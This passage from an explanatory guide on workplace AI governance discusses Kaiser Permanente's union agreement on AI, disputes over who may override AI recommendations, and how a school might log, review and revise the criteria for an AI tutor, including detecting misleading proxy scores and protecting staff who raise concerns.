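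Nurses are asking for a similar role. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that companies develop clinical tools without nurses' input and that nurses don't govern those tools. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he told Hagland (2026) that a hospital redesigning its emergency department needs nurses with expertise in clinical informatics and a nurse who works in triage. A project team that writes only "nurses" in its table could easily leave out either the informatics nurses, who understand how an alert moves through the record, or the triage nurse, who knows what work it interrupts.

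*AI and Technology* (2025), Kaiser Permanente's agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, covers the Alliance's members, about 62,000 Kaiser staff. Under the agreement, a task force of five union and five management members discusses planned systems and makes recommendations. Kaiser must also inform the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. The union has no right to choose or block a system.

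In *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) call the agreement a landmark. They observed the negotiations, but Kochan had also presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers, so they aren't entirely neutral. Their account is most useful on the issues the two sides couldn't settle.

Union members wanted to help define the problems that AI should solve, but managers sometimes said workers couldn't realistically take part before implementation planning began. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to grievances because inception is hard to define. Union members also suggested joining the existing technology committees, but managers objected that these dealt with financial and confidential matters. Workers can hardly question the criteria for a tool they don't know about, but when union members asked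 for a list of the AI tools already in use, managers said it might not be feasible to make one.

The negotiators also argued about who could override an AI recommendation. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions. Union members asked about staff without licences, who may also have good reasons to disagree with the software. The final agreement calls for "the ability to intervene, as appropriate" but does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

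The AI terms survived two strikes and the collapse of national pay talks and became part of each local contract, but the dispute over control continued. When Kaiser nurses protested in July 2026, the company said it would continue the discussions through collective bargaining, according to MedCity News (2026).

Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic are also shaping AI investments and the design of tools. This consultation may influence what the employers buy, but it isn't a right to refuse a purchase. Kochan and colleagues also mention union agreements on AI with hotel and casino operators and with film and television producers. They argue that workers need bargaining power as well as committees to be heard.

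### Reopening a criterion

To revise a criterion sensibly, a team needs records of how the system has worked. For each output, the team should log the software version, the threshold or prompt in use, what the person did with the output, and why. The Australian standard also suggests measuring how many users abandon a system and how often people must intervene. The AI Act requires organizations to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a school that wants to compare a tutor's advice in September with exam results the following summer.

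The reason for an action matters because the same behaviour can point to different decisions. Suppose teachers ignore a third of the tutor's warnings, and the software asks them why:

- "The pupil wasn't stuck" is a reason to reconsider the threshold.
- "I already knew" is a reason to count only warnings that arrive before the teacher has noticed the problem.
- "I had no time" is a reason for the head teacher to reconsider staffing, or the promise that a teacher will respond.

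Without these answers, an engineer might raise the threshold in all three cases.

Workarounds often mean that the designers made a false assumption. If pupils open second accounts to practise where their mistakes won't count, they probably think of the tutor as a test. Before banning the extra accounts, the head teacher should ask whether pupils need a way to practise without a record.

Complaints may be about the purpose itself. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses say that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. A new threshold wouldn't answer that complaint. The nurses also have personal reasons to dislike surveillance, so a manager should check their claim against other evidence, such as how many callers need emergency care soon after the call.

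A score that rises while outcomes stay the same suggests a bad proxy. Suppose the share of pupils who pass the tutor's weekly question rises from 60% to 80%, but the share who pass the teachers' own test stays at 55%. Pupils may be sharing the weekly questions, or learning their format instead of algebra. The school can detect this only if the teachers' test is independent of the tutor.

The team should also decide in advance how large a change calls for a review, because results from small samples vary by chance. On the high setting, 12 of 30 warnings are correct in a typical week, or 40%. Chance alone would push that share below 25% in about two of the 39 weeks in a school year. It would almost never push the share that low over four weeks combined, so a four-week average is a better trigger. A single dangerous output should start a review at once.

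Anyone who uses the system or is affected by its results should be able to ask for a review by describing a case that the criterion got wrong. The person who decides should have to reply in writing by a set date. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, an organization updates its assessment when it considers that something has changed, but a parent, for example, may notice a problem before the school does.

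People also need to be able to make requests without risking their jobs. In a lawsuit reported by MedCity News, a former research operations director at Mayo Clinic alleges that the clinic demoted and fired her after she repeatedly warned that its AI projects were cutting corners on privacy and safety. The report doesn't establish that her allegation is true. A school could reduce the risk by letting staff send requests directly to the governors.

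Reviews can also lower the standard to whatever the system can manage, which is the more worrying form of criteria drift. A developer waiting for payment shouldn't be able to approve an easier criterion, and the head teacher who chose the product shouldn't be able to approve one alone. For a term after any change, the school should report the tutor's results under both the old and new criteria, so that parents can see whether the tutor improved or the test got easier.
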